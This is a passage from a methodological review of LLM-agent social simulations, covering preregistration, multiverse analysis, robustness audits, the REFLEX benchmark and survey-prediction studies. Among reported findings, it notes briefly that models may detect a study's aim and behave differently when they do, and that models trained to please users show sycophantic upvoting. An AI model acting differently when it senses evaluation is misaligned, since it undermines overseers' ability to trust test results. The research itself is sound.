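| Sampling | Four temperatures, or low or high reasoning effort | Three temperatures, or low or high reasoning effort |
| Facts about each person | None, age and gender, or extensive | All other survey answers, or a set without party, ideology or vote |
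| Prompt | All questions at once, one scale at a time, or one question at a time | Interview, narrative profile or bullet points |
| Configurations | 252 | 66 |

One scale in Study 1 measured belief that people get what they deserve, and another measured gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The two scores had a correlation of 0.26 among the 85 people, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. GPT-3.5 came closest, at 0.24, when it was given extensive personal details and one question at a time at a temperature of 1. The same setup gave 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

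Cummins ran each configuration once, so chance may explain part of those jumps, but it can't explain the whole range. If every configuration had a true correlation of 0.21, the average across configurations, about 95% of samples of 85 would give correlations between 0.01 and 0.41. The human figure is uncertain too. When Cummins used half of the people to predict the correlation in the other half, the median error was 0.24, close to the 0.26 for simulated samples. The study is therefore better evidence that results vary across configurations than that configurations are worse than a small human sample.

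No configuration was best on every measure. Configurations that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale tended to estimate the correlation between the scales less accurately.

Study 2 repeated part of a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, which had found that simulated respondents reproduced the pattern of associations among survey answers, such as the link between party and vote. The original simulated pattern correlated with the human one at 0.72. Across Cummins's alternative configurations, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Only 53 of the 66 configurations gave enough usable answers for this comparison, because some models refused to guess a person's race, gender or age. Without those three questions, all 66 were usable and the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.86.

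Cummins suggests choosing a configuration on one part of the human data and testing it on the rest. In Study 1, the best configuration missed the correlation by 0.003 in the half used to choose it and by 0.381 in the other half. In Study 2, which had far more participants, the match fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

He warns against assuming that these results extend to simulations of interacting agents. The results also concern resemblance to human data, not treatment effects, and two configurations could produce different correlations but the same effect of a notice. Even so, a simulation researcher can't assume that a reasonable configuration will give a typical answer.

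### What to put in a registration

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting data. Psychologists adopted it after large replication projects failed to reproduce many published results. In one 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did. According to Vaccaro, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as one would expect if registration reduces selective reporting.

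Her template for AI agents requires exact model versions, access dates, sampling settings, retry limits and every prompt word for word. It also requires the researcher to report how many prompts they tried in the pilot, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts is often normal in design, but readers need to know about it because the researcher may have chosen the fifteenth because of the result it gave.

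For the strong version of the reservoir claim, a registration could look like this.

| Item | Entry for the invented village |
|---|---|
| Claim and direction | Showing everyone a list of names and withdrawals raises the share within quota, compared with keeping withdrawals private |
| Smallest effect of interest | 0.05 |
| Treatment texts | The complete named list, the list without names, and the irrelevant notice on the private village's board |
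| Wordings | 40 of the 1,024 approved combinations, drawn after registration; none may drop out after the draw |
| Models | Three exact versions with equal weight, their providers and all sampling settings; if one disappears, the three-model claim remains untested |
| Runs | 3 per wording, condition and model, or 40 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,080 |
| Outcome code | The script that calculates the share; after two unreadable replies it counts a withdrawal as outside quota, and a second analysis counts it as within |
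| Success | The 95% interval for the average rise lies entirely above 0.05, and the estimate is positive in every model |
| Failure | The interval lies entirely below 0.05, or the interval for any one model lies entirely below zero |
| Claim about names | Fails if the list without names produces more than half the rise of the named list |
| Pilot history | Six wordings on two models, with all results attached |

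A result that meets neither the success nor the failure rule leaves the main claim undecided. Without this third outcome, a researcher could present an imprecise null result as a refutation, or dismiss a clear failure as a lack of data. With the spread between wordings and runs assumed above, 40 wordings give a standard error of about 0.035 for one model. If the true rise is 0.15, there is about an 80% chance that the whole interval will be above 0.05, and averaging over three models should raise that chance.

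The outcome code needs particular care when a language model does the scoring. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which concerns models that label texts, describes two risks. A configuration chosen at random from the reasonable ones may lead to a false conclusion, and someone who wants a particular false conclusion may be able to find a configuration that produces it. Both risks are small here because the villagers answer with numbers. If the study instead scored conversations for trust, the registration would have to include the scoring model's version and prompt, and a rule for refusals.

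### Whether the runs came first

A dated registration doesn't prove that the researcher hadn't already run the simulation. Secretly running a large experiment on people beforehand would be slow and expensive, but *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that anyone can run a released model, inspect the results and immediately revise the analysis, as often as they like. The paper concludes that traditional preregistration can't protect this kind of research.

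Drawing the wordings after registration makes cheating harder, because the researcher can't choose favourable ones. The registration could name the next day's draw of a public lottery and a rule for turning its numbers into 40 wordings. A dishonest researcher could still run all 1,024 combinations in advance and register the study only if the average was high. But that average is what the study estimates for each model, so the claim would still be true of those texts. The lottery can't prevent a researcher from writing several sets of text blocks and registering the set that works best.

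A stronger safeguard, suggested by the paper's title, is to register the study before the model it will test is released. Outsiders can't run the model before then, but a prompt tuned on its predecessor may still work if the two models are similar. A failure to find the effect would also be ambiguous, because the effect might be real in the older models but absent from the new one. Once the model is out, the researcher can rerun the study, so the registration has to fix the texts, the code and the number of runs.

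An independent team can check more than the timing. If it receives only the claim and the estimand and writes its own prompts for the simulated village, matching results show that the finding doesn't depend on the first team's text. A team that receives the finished prompts checks only whether the first team reported its runs honestly. Even separate teams may make similar choices, especially if both ask the same model for paraphrases.

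A random draw takes almost no effort, so any study with a paraphrase ensemble can use one. The other two safeguards make more sense for a claim that somebody may act on. Registration is useful even without proof of timing, because it prevents unreported changes afterwards. It also makes pilot runs harder to hide, since a researcher who tried fifteen prompts would have to lie to register "no pilot runs", whereas in an ordinary paper they could just leave the trials out.

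### Registered studies so far

Some researchers already register multi-agent simulations. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports four studies of safety interventions in groups of agents, across 16 languages. The first was exploratory, and the researchers formed its hypotheses after seeing other results. They registered the second between its exploratory and confirmatory stages, and the third before collecting data. They registered the fourth, then filed two updates because they had to substitute models. On a smaller scale, Wang and colleagues registered a single prediction, about the kitchen inspector in a new story.

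*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) is a benchmark study, not a social simulation, but it reports departures from its plan unusually clearly. The main design had 30 tasks, 2 user languages, 6 simulated users, 4 agents and 3 repetitions, for a total of 4,320 episodes. The researchers planned to include an agent from another company in an additional experiment, but they dropped that agent under a preregistered stopping rule after a 120-episode pilot showed none of the failures they wanted to study. The paper states that, as a result, nobody has yet checked the finding on an independent model. The researchers also planned to review 200 failed episodes but found only 106 in their archive, so they reviewed all 106.

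### Multiverse analysis

Registration commits the researcher to one set of choices. Multiverse analysis instead repeats the analysis under many reasonable sets of choices and reports all the results. Steegen and colleagues introduced it in 2016 by reanalyzing a disputed study of how women's menstrual cycles and relationship status affect their political preferences. They tried every combination of reasonable choices and found that the result depended heavily on the definition of "single".

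Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, define a multiverse by a search space, which contains the choices to vary, and an evaluation function, which is the result to calculate for each combination. In one case they compared two methods of training an image classifier, Adam and SGD with momentum, at different learning rates. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates, and Adam did better outside it. Papers that each tested a few settings could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

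For the village, the evaluation function should be the effect of the notice rather than the level of compliance. Twelve wordings, three models, two temperatures and two memory formats make 144 combinations. Counting unreadable replies in two ways doubles this to 288 estimates without requiring more runs. With ten runs with the notice and ten without it for each combination, the whole multiverse takes 2,880 runs. When that is too many, Bell and colleagues' approach is to run a sample of the combinations, fit a statistical model to the results, and use the model to choose the next combinations that will reduce uncertainty most.

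A specification curve plots the estimates in one graph, sorted from lowest to highest, with a panel underneath that marks which choices produced each one. If every estimate from one model sits at the low end, the reader can see it immediately.

Adding ten near-copies of a favourable prompt would raise the share of positive estimates, so that share is not the probability that the claim is true. The researcher should therefore register the search space as well. Some choices, such as refilling the reservoir every round, change the estimand, so their results belong in a separate curve.

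### TRAILS and the audit card

The Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations (TRAILS), a checklist by Ye and colleagues, makes it easier to decide what to vary. It has five dimensions of representation and eight of design. The examples here are for the invented village.

| Kind | Dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Representational format | Personas as prose or as a list |
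| Representation | Instruction hierarchy | The quota in the standing instructions or in each round's message |
| Representation | Linguistic framing | "Draw water" or "take water" |
| Representation | Context representation | Past withdrawals as a table or as sentences |
| Representation | Interaction sequencing | A different opening line in the first conversation |
| Design | Model substrate | Another model or temperature |
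| Design | Agent specification | Patient or ambitious villagers |
| Design | Internal state and cognition | With or without a step for reflecting on the day |
| Design | Memory and temporality | Memory of two rounds or of all ten |
| Design | Interaction protocol | With or without talk between rounds |
| Design | Intervention design | A new list every round or every second round |
| Design | Environment structure | One reservoir or two |
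| Design | Population and scale | Four villagers or twelve |

TRAILS leaves out measurement, so the researcher has to examine the outcome code and the statistical analysis separately.

The same paper's Social Simulation Audit Card turns the checklist into a procedure:

1. State the claim, how far it is meant to generalise, and what must stay true for it to survive, such as the direction of an effect or a minimum size.
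2. Place each planned change in TRAILS and decide whether it is context-relevant, meaning that it has a meaningful counterpart in human life or in theory.
3. Register the changes, the models, the number of runs and the criterion for survival, and list the dimensions left untested.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each result and whether the claim met the criterion.
5. Limit the claim to what the results support.

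The last step is to give the claim one of four verdicts. A claim is *robust* if it meets the criterion under every tested change and the tests have enough coverage and precision. It is *scope-limited* if it holds under only some of the context-relevant conditions, and *implementation-sensitive* if a context-irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion. It is *inconclusive* if the tests were too few or too imprecise.

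Ye and colleagues' audits show why the criterion has to come first. They judged the claim of stable cooperation in GPT-5.2 implementation-sensitive because the persona's format changed cooperation so much. Their audit of the claim that the social network formed an echo chamber was inconclusive because they had measured how much each choice changed the clustering of opinions, but had not specified how much clustering counts as an echo chamber.

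The criterion in an audit of the reservoir claim could be a rise of at least 0.05. These invented results are for one model, with 240 runs in each row.

| Version | Context-relevant? | Rise with the notice (95% interval) | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original village | – | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) | Yes |
| Personas as a list | No | 0.14 (0.07 to 0.21) | Yes |
| Past withdrawals as sentences | No | 0.15 (0.08 to 0.22) | Yes |
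| No talk between rounds | Yes | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) | No |
| Twelve villagers | Yes | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | Undecided |

The verdict is scope-limited. For this model, the notice raises compliance in villages of four whose members can talk, but estimating the effect in larger villages requires more runs. If the −0.03 had come from changing the list of personas instead, the verdict would be implementation-sensitive, which is much more damaging.

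The verdict therefore depends on the labels in the middle column, so a researcher with an awkward result has a reason to relabel the choice that produced it as context-relevant. Registering the labels and the reasons for them in advance prevents this.

### Adjusting a simulation until the effect appears

Much of a simulation's design takes place before anyone could sensibly register it. Matyas and colleagues documented this stage in detail in their April 2026 Concordia study, which turned three theories of attitude change into agents. In Leon Festinger's theory, conflict between what people think and do causes discomfort, which they relieve by changing an attitude. Elliot Aronson restricts this to conflicts that threaten a person's view of themselves as moral or competent. In Daryl Bem's theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, so no discomfort is needed. The team implemented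 each theory as a sequence of prompts that an agent works through before acting, and included a fourth, minimal agent without such a sequence.

The agents took part in versions of three classic experiments. One was the peg-turning experiment. In the original, people paid $1 to call a dull task enjoyable later rated it more highly than people paid $20. In the simulated version, agents in the control group described the task to the next participant without being told to praise it. The table gives average ratings of the task on a scale from −5 to 5, and each simulated average comes from 50 simulations.

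| Condition | Original study | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| $200 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Control | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |

All three theories reproduced the higher rating for the smaller payment, and the minimal agent didn't. But the early versions of the simulations had often failed, and the researchers kept testing and adjusting until the agents showed the known effects:

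- Agents turned the dull task into meditation or a test of concentration. The researchers had the experimenter rule out any test of skill, narrowed the question about what the agent does next, and added a memory of finding the task tedious.
- Agents didn't reliably treat $5 as little or $200 as a lot, and some helped simply because the experimenter seemed stressed. The researchers repeatedly stated in memory how the agent valued the money.
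- In an experiment on choosing between consumer products, agents distrusted the manufacturers. The researchers gave them a memory of having "no ethical concerns" about the study and defined desirability as net usefulness.
- In an experiment on eating a worm, agents objected on grounds of animal welfare or research ethics, or treated it as an adventure. The researchers presented the waiting period as an official part of the procedure.
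- Writing about a personal value should have reduced attitude change but at first increased it. The researchers then chose values that suited each task, such as helpfulness.

Some of these adjustments changed the treatment. The $5 text says that the agent agreed even though the payment was small, while the $200 text says only that the agent agreed. The conditions therefore differ in the payment, in whether the text comments on its size, and in whether the text points out a conflict. In the product experiment, only agents with a hard choice read that they were deliberating over a dilemma. The Festinger agent's instructions also say that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it, which nearly describes the expected result.

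The researchers adjusted the agents until the effect appeared, so the agents' success in these experiments is not an independent test of the theories. The standard errors cover only variation between the 50 simulations of the final version, not the search that led to it. The minimal agent's failure is evidence that the theory-based prompts contribute something. However, the researchers had tuned the surroundings for the other agents, and the minimal agent also lacked those agents' extra reasoning steps. An agent with equally long but irrelevant reasoning would have been a better control.

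Matyas and colleagues argue that making these adjustments reveals conditions that the original theories left unstated, such as trust in the experimenter. They present the results as evidence that the mechanisms can produce the effects, not as precise fits. The results support this, since for each theory at least one combination of agent and setting produces the expected pattern. But all three rival theories succeeded, so the results give little reason to prefer one of them. Matyas and colleagues also say that the study still needs systematic tests of wording and of individual reasoning steps. On the audit card, a claim that any of these mechanisms reliably causes attitude change in simulated agents would be inconclusive.

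The simulation's designers could keep the benefits of adjustment and make a stronger claim if they finished adjusting the text before looking at the effect of payment. Researchers who study boredom in people pilot a task to make sure it is boring. The designers could do the same in the control condition alone, adjusting the text until agents rate the task as dull and the experimenter as trustworthy. They would then freeze the design, register it, and compare the payment conditions once, using new wordings and another model. A fourth classic experiment that nobody had used during the adjustments would be an even harder test.

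## Checking simulated effects against outside evidence

A simulated effect can hold under every wording and model a researcher tries and still be wrong about people. Language models learn from similar text, and developers train most of them to be agreeable assistants, so different models can share an error. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, a study of simulated reactions to Serbian social media posts, reports a bias of up to 13 percentage points towards positive reactions. The bias was consistent across models and prompts, so rewording the prompt would not have exposed it.

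In the invented village, the effect of the public notice under one wording is

simulated effect = T + b + w + chance

where T is the effect among real villagers, b is the error that all the tested models and wordings share, and w is what the particular wording adds. Averaging over wordings shrinks w, and more runs shrink the chance part, but b stays the same size. If T is 0.02 and b is 0.13, larger studies will converge on 0.15. A simulation that passes the test of selective robustness can have the same problem. To estimate b, the researcher needs evidence from people, which is also how the inverted-U demand curve in the shopping experiment came to light.

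### When human data are the wrong standard

This test applies to claims about people, including most policy claims on the claim ladder, but not to claims about the models themselves. Suppose an irrigation district plans to let language-model agents schedule farmers' water withdrawals and wants to know whether the agents withdraw less when they can see one another's requests. Whether people would do the same is irrelevant to that question, and b is part of the behaviour under study.

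The district should instead worry that the result holds for only one model, or only in a story about a village. It needs to test models from several developers and repeat the test whenever a supplier replaces a model. The agents should have the same prompts, tools and memory as in real use, and should run for as long. They could receive live data and make recommendations while a human operator still controls the valves. This would also make the test look like ordinary work, which matters because current models can often guess the aim of a simulated study and may behave differently when they do.

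### Thirty classic experiments

Zheng and colleagues' REFLEX benchmark tests whether simulated groups reproduce the effects found in 30 classic human experiments. One experiment tested whether people contribute more to a common pot when they can punish free riders, and another tested whether an initial upvote attracts further upvotes.

Each model is tested on the experiments in two ways. In the prediction test, it predicts the direction of the effect from a description of the scenario and the intervention. In the simulation test, it plays all the participants, usually in groups of 4 to 16 over several rounds. The agents see only what a participant could see, and ordinary code computes the consequences of their actions. The agents' personality profiles come from a public survey, and each experiment runs with five different samples of profiles.

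For each sample, let Y₁ and Y₀ be the average outcomes with and without the treatment. Let h be +1 if the human study found an increase and −1 if it found a decrease. Then

e = h × (Y₁ − Y₀)

The result is aligned if e is positive, reversed if e is negative, and null if e is zero. The benchmark's main measure is

net directional score = share aligned − share reversed

which runs from −1 to 1. In GLM-5.3's simulations, 66.0% of results were aligned and 20.7% reversed, for a score of 0.453. Tossing a coin would give an expected score of zero, and so would a simulation in which no treatment ever had an effect. The size of the effect doesn't count.

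| Model | Prediction score | Simulation score | Share reversed in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.847 | 0.453 | 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.800 | 0.293 | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.753 | 0.287 | 29.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.713 | 0.200 | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.707 | 0.260 | 29.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.680 | 0.307 | 30.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.647 | 0.260 | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.533 | 0.140 | 35.3% |

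Every model scored higher at predicting effects than at producing them, and the 95% interval for each gap excludes zero. But the expected effect is an increase in 27 of the 30 experiments, so a model that always answered "increase" would score 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 at prediction, and only GLM-5.3 scored higher than that.

The simulation scores may also be too low, because almost any difference from zero counts as a direction, even one due to chance. If every simulated effect were truly in the right direction but only as large as its standard error, about 84% of results would be aligned and 16% reversed, for a score of 0.68.

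Chance can't explain the errors that all the models share. In one experiment, each participant tries to pick a different colour from their neighbours in a network, and adding long-range links should help. On average, the links made the result worse in all eight models. In another, letting people opt out of a public project should help, but the simulations gave the opposite result in 90% of cases. Across all 1,200 results, the outcome depended mostly on the experiment and hardly on the model. Partial eta squared, a common measure of how much a factor explains, was 0.353 for the experiment and 0.015 for the model. A result that holds in all eight models could therefore still be a shared error.

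One of the experiments is similar to the reservoir study. Agents draw on a shared resource and see either what each agent took or only the total. The score was 0.075, but this is little evidence of how publicity affects withdrawals. Under both conditions, the agents took more than 80% of the stock in the first round, and only 4% to 5% of it was left after the second, so there was almost nothing left to conserve. The human reference is also an imperfect match because it comes from a 1991 study by Sell and Wilson of contributions to public goods, not withdrawals.

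Zheng and colleagues tested whether their simulated environments could reproduce the human results at all. They had GLM-5.3 write fixed rules for the agents, then ran the simulations with those rules instead of a language model. The rules scored 0.853, and their average effect had the expected direction in all 30 experiments. This shows that the environments allow the right results. It doesn't show that people follow such rules, because GLM-5.3 had information about how each environment worked when it wrote them, and possibly about the published findings too.

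### Right about individuals, wrong about the effect

Zheng and colleagues call their explanation a bias cascade, in which small differences between models and people build up on the way from a social condition to a group outcome. They prove two propositions by constructing an example for each.

First, simulated people can have the same beliefs as real people and still act differently. Suppose a treatment raises the share of people who think cooperation benefits them from 1/4 to 3/4, both in reality and in the simulation. Real people cooperate exactly when they think it benefits them, so their cooperation rate also rises from 1/4 to 3/4. The simulated people always cooperate, so the treatment doesn't change their cooperation rate.

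The upvoting experiment had a similar result. GLM-5.3 correctly predicted that an initial upvote would attract more upvotes, but in a sample run, all 12 simulated readers upvoted the comment whether its score started at −1, 0 or +1. Zheng and colleagues suggest that training models to please users may have caused this.

The second proposition is that matching every individual's action probabilities isn't enough either. The example is the two-player game described earlier, in which each player repeats a random choice of 0 or 1. If player 2 can see player 1's choice, however, a human player 2 copies it and a simulated player 2 picks the opposite. The four possible pairs of first choices are equally likely, and each cell below gives player 1's choice followed by player 2's.

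| First round | Second round, choice hidden | Second round, choice visible, humans | Second round, choice visible, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Share that match | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

In every column, each player chooses 1 in two of the four rows, so each player's choices alone can't distinguish the models from people. The matching rates differ because they depend on how the two players' choices are paired.

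This problem does not affect every outcome. In the invented village, the share of withdrawals within quota is an average of 40 individual actions. If the simulated villagers had the right probability of keeping to the quota in every round, both with and without the notice, the notice's average effect on that share would also be right. The simulated chance of the reservoir running dry could still be wrong, because it depends on whether several villagers draw heavily at the same time. But a researcher who knew how real villagers behave with and without the notice would already know the notice's effect.

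### What affected the score

Zheng and colleagues varied several parts of the simulation with GLM-5.3, which scored 0.453 in the main experiment.

- **Wording.** The five paraphrases of the role instruction mentioned earlier gave scores from 0.220 to 0.593. Both extremes differed significantly from the original.
- **Group size.** The score was 0.427 with one and a half times as many agents and 0.520 with twice as many. Neither change was significant, but the intervals are wide enough to include changes of more than 0.15 in either direction for at least one of the sizes.
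- **Information.** Neutral background on the experiment gave 0.433, and historical material about related classic studies gave 0.413. Giving the agents the model's own prediction of the result gave 0.520, which was not a significant improvement.

They also sorted the experiments by causal chain length, the number of stages between the treatment and the outcome. The average scores here come from each experiment's published results across all eight models.

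| Causal chain | Experiments | Average simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment directly changes what someone sees or earns, and one action settles the outcome | 4 | 0.54 |
| One response from another agent or the environment comes in between | 9 | 0.34 |
| The outcome builds up in the group over several rounds | 9 | 0.29 |
| The outcome depends on strategic expectations, combining information or passing on culture | 8 | 0.08 |

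The decline fits a bias cascade, and a regression found that longer chains were significantly associated with worse results. The association appeared only when the model had predicted the direction correctly, which suggests that knowledge gets lost along the chain. But the researchers coded the chains by hand, and experiments with long chains differ in other ways, such as how much coordination they need. There are also big exceptions. An experiment in the last row, on taking breaks from group problem-solving, scored a perfect 1.00, while one with a short chain, on opting out of public projects, scored −0.80. The reservoir study, where grudges and water levels build up over ten rounds, would probably belong in the third row.

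### Predicted and observed effects

The best-known evidence in favour of simulated participants comes from surveys. The 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated the answers under each condition, and the difference between the average answers was the predicted effect. These predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

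The researchers later published a revised version of the study in *Nature*. The correlation remained high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't account for all of it. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of experts' combined forecasts. The model also systematically overestimated effect sizes.

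A model's predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still greatly overestimate them, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If four messages truly raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points and a model predicts 3, 6, 9 and 12, the correlation is 1 but every prediction is three times too large. A campaign could use such a model to choose its best message, but a researcher couldn't use it to determine whether the public notice raises compliance by at least 0.05.

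Other studies have found similar exaggeration. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects from psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of interactions. The claim that the notice works better on ambitious villagers is a claim about an interaction. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in human samples, depending on the model. If a single model produced significant results for 80% of real effects and 83% of absent ones, a significant result from it would be no evidence that people show the effect.

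*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* reports a test in which realistic answers were a poor guide to accurate effects. The researchers used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries, who had each received either one of 11 climate-change interventions or none. They simulated every participant with three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). The outcomes, all rescaled to 0–100, were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task in which people's effort funded tree planting.

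The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, slightly more than two regressions, which were off by 23.0 and 23.7. Their estimates of treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice as much as the regressions. Some error was inevitable because the human effects are noisy, with an average of only about 80 people per country receiving each intervention. This noise also makes it harder to interpret the weak correlation (0.10) across countries between how realistic the simulated answers were and how accurate the simulated effects were.

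The prompt experiment is more worrying for anyone who tunes a simulation on ordinary survey data. The researchers chose between prompts using only data from people who had received no intervention. In all three models, a prompt that included answers from six similar real people gave the most accurate individual answers, but it made the simulated treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude and the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that guided the model through a theory of environmental values made the effects more accurate in eight of nine combinations, but selecting for accurate individual answers wouldn't have consistently picked it.

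The models did worst on behaviour. When the researchers reversed the persuasive content of an intervention, simulated beliefs and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but simulated tree planting followed no consistent pattern. The correlation between believing in climate change and planting trees was only 0.11 among real people, but in GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based one. The model seems to have predicted people's actions from their beliefs. The reservoir study may have the same problem, because its outcome is what villagers do, not what they think of quotas.

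Success on past experiments may not carry over to new ones. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that models predicting human behaviour from task descriptions could reverse true relationships under new conditions, and that standard validation missed this. Realism can also vary by language. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, trained a small Llama model to imitate replies on X. The sentiment of its replies correlated with that of the real replies at 0.59 in English but only 0.25 in German. They recommend measuring realism in the same setting where researchers fitted the simulation.

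How a researcher can check a simulated effect depends on the available human data. If an experiment has already tested the same treatment, the researcher should compare the simulated effect directly with the human one. If only similar experiments exist, they can help correct the size of the simulated effect, and a small human pilot can check the correction. If neither kind of experiment exists, the researcher can test whether the agents respond sensibly to changes in the treatment, but sensible responses don't establish that the effect is accurate.

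The obvious way to check the invented village's results is to have real groups of four play the same ten rounds. If those groups varied as much as the simulated runs did, the study would need 224 people to detect an effect of 0.15 and about 2,000 to detect one of 0.05, based on the sample sizes calculated earlier. Recruiting that many people is expensive, which explains why simulations are appealing and why so few of them have a human comparison.

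### The dispute over validation

Researchers disagree about how much these problems should limit the use of simulations. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problems are tractable. Besides the survey experiments, it cites a model that outperformed existing cognitive models after being fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments. It also cites simulations of 1,052 real people, built from long interviews, which predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did. The paper notes that most studies have used only a few of the methods that could improve accuracy.

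"LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method" lists five obstacles: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like results from mechanisms unlike human ones, and poor generalisation to new situations. Its proposed remedies include giving the model richer personal information, fine-tuning it on social science data, and prompting it to predict as an expert instead of playing a role. For now, the paper recommends simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

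Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, are more sceptical. They point out that validation was already a problem for classical agent-based models, which other researchers could rarely replicate and whose findings sometimes turned out to come from software bugs. Language models add opaque decisions, random outputs and stereotyped characters. These models are also trained on scientific literature, so an apparently emergent pattern may just reproduce a published result.

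In their review, Larooij and Törnberg found that studies often judged simulations by whether the behaviour looked plausible, or by outcomes only loosely connected to the proposed mechanism. They argue that language-model simulations currently lack the advantages of both simple classical models, which can show how a few visible assumptions produce a result, and data-driven models, which can be judged by how well they fit the data.

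Li and Tao respond to Anthis and colleagues, whom they read as claiming that sufficiently human-like agents would produce realistic societies without much attention to the environment. They object that even excellent agents don't determine who sees which information or how rules are enforced. For example, a simulation in which agents only exchange messages may be unable to represent a policy that works by changing what appears in people's feeds. They also address the worry that a detailed environment would bring back the rigid rules of classical models, replying that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and schedules, where they are harder to find.

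This disagreement is partly about what "human-like" means. Anthis and colleagues focus mainly on replacing data from individual research subjects, and much of their evidence consists of survey answers. The two-player game shows that such evidence can't validate a group simulation. But it doesn't show that simulating individuals accurately is insufficient in principle, because the group effect would have been right if the simulated player had responded as a human does to seeing the other player's choice. Researchers therefore need to test how agents respond to the situations that arise during a run, and check the environment that creates those situations.

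Whether the advice to use simulations for pilots is sound depends on what happens to the rejected ideas. A false positive leads to one unnecessary human study, but a reversed effect can make a researcher drop an intervention that works, and no later study will correct the mistake. Even GLM-5.3 reversed about a fifth of the effects in REFLEX. Hewitt and colleagues' results give reasonable support for using a model to rank survey messages before testing them on people, but there is much less support for using a simulated village to decide which policies to try in real villages.

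Researchers could test a simulation more fairly than by replaying classic studies if they registered its predicted effects for group experiments that nobody has run yet, then ran those experiments with people. The results couldn't be in the model's training data, and the researchers couldn't adjust the simulation to fit them.
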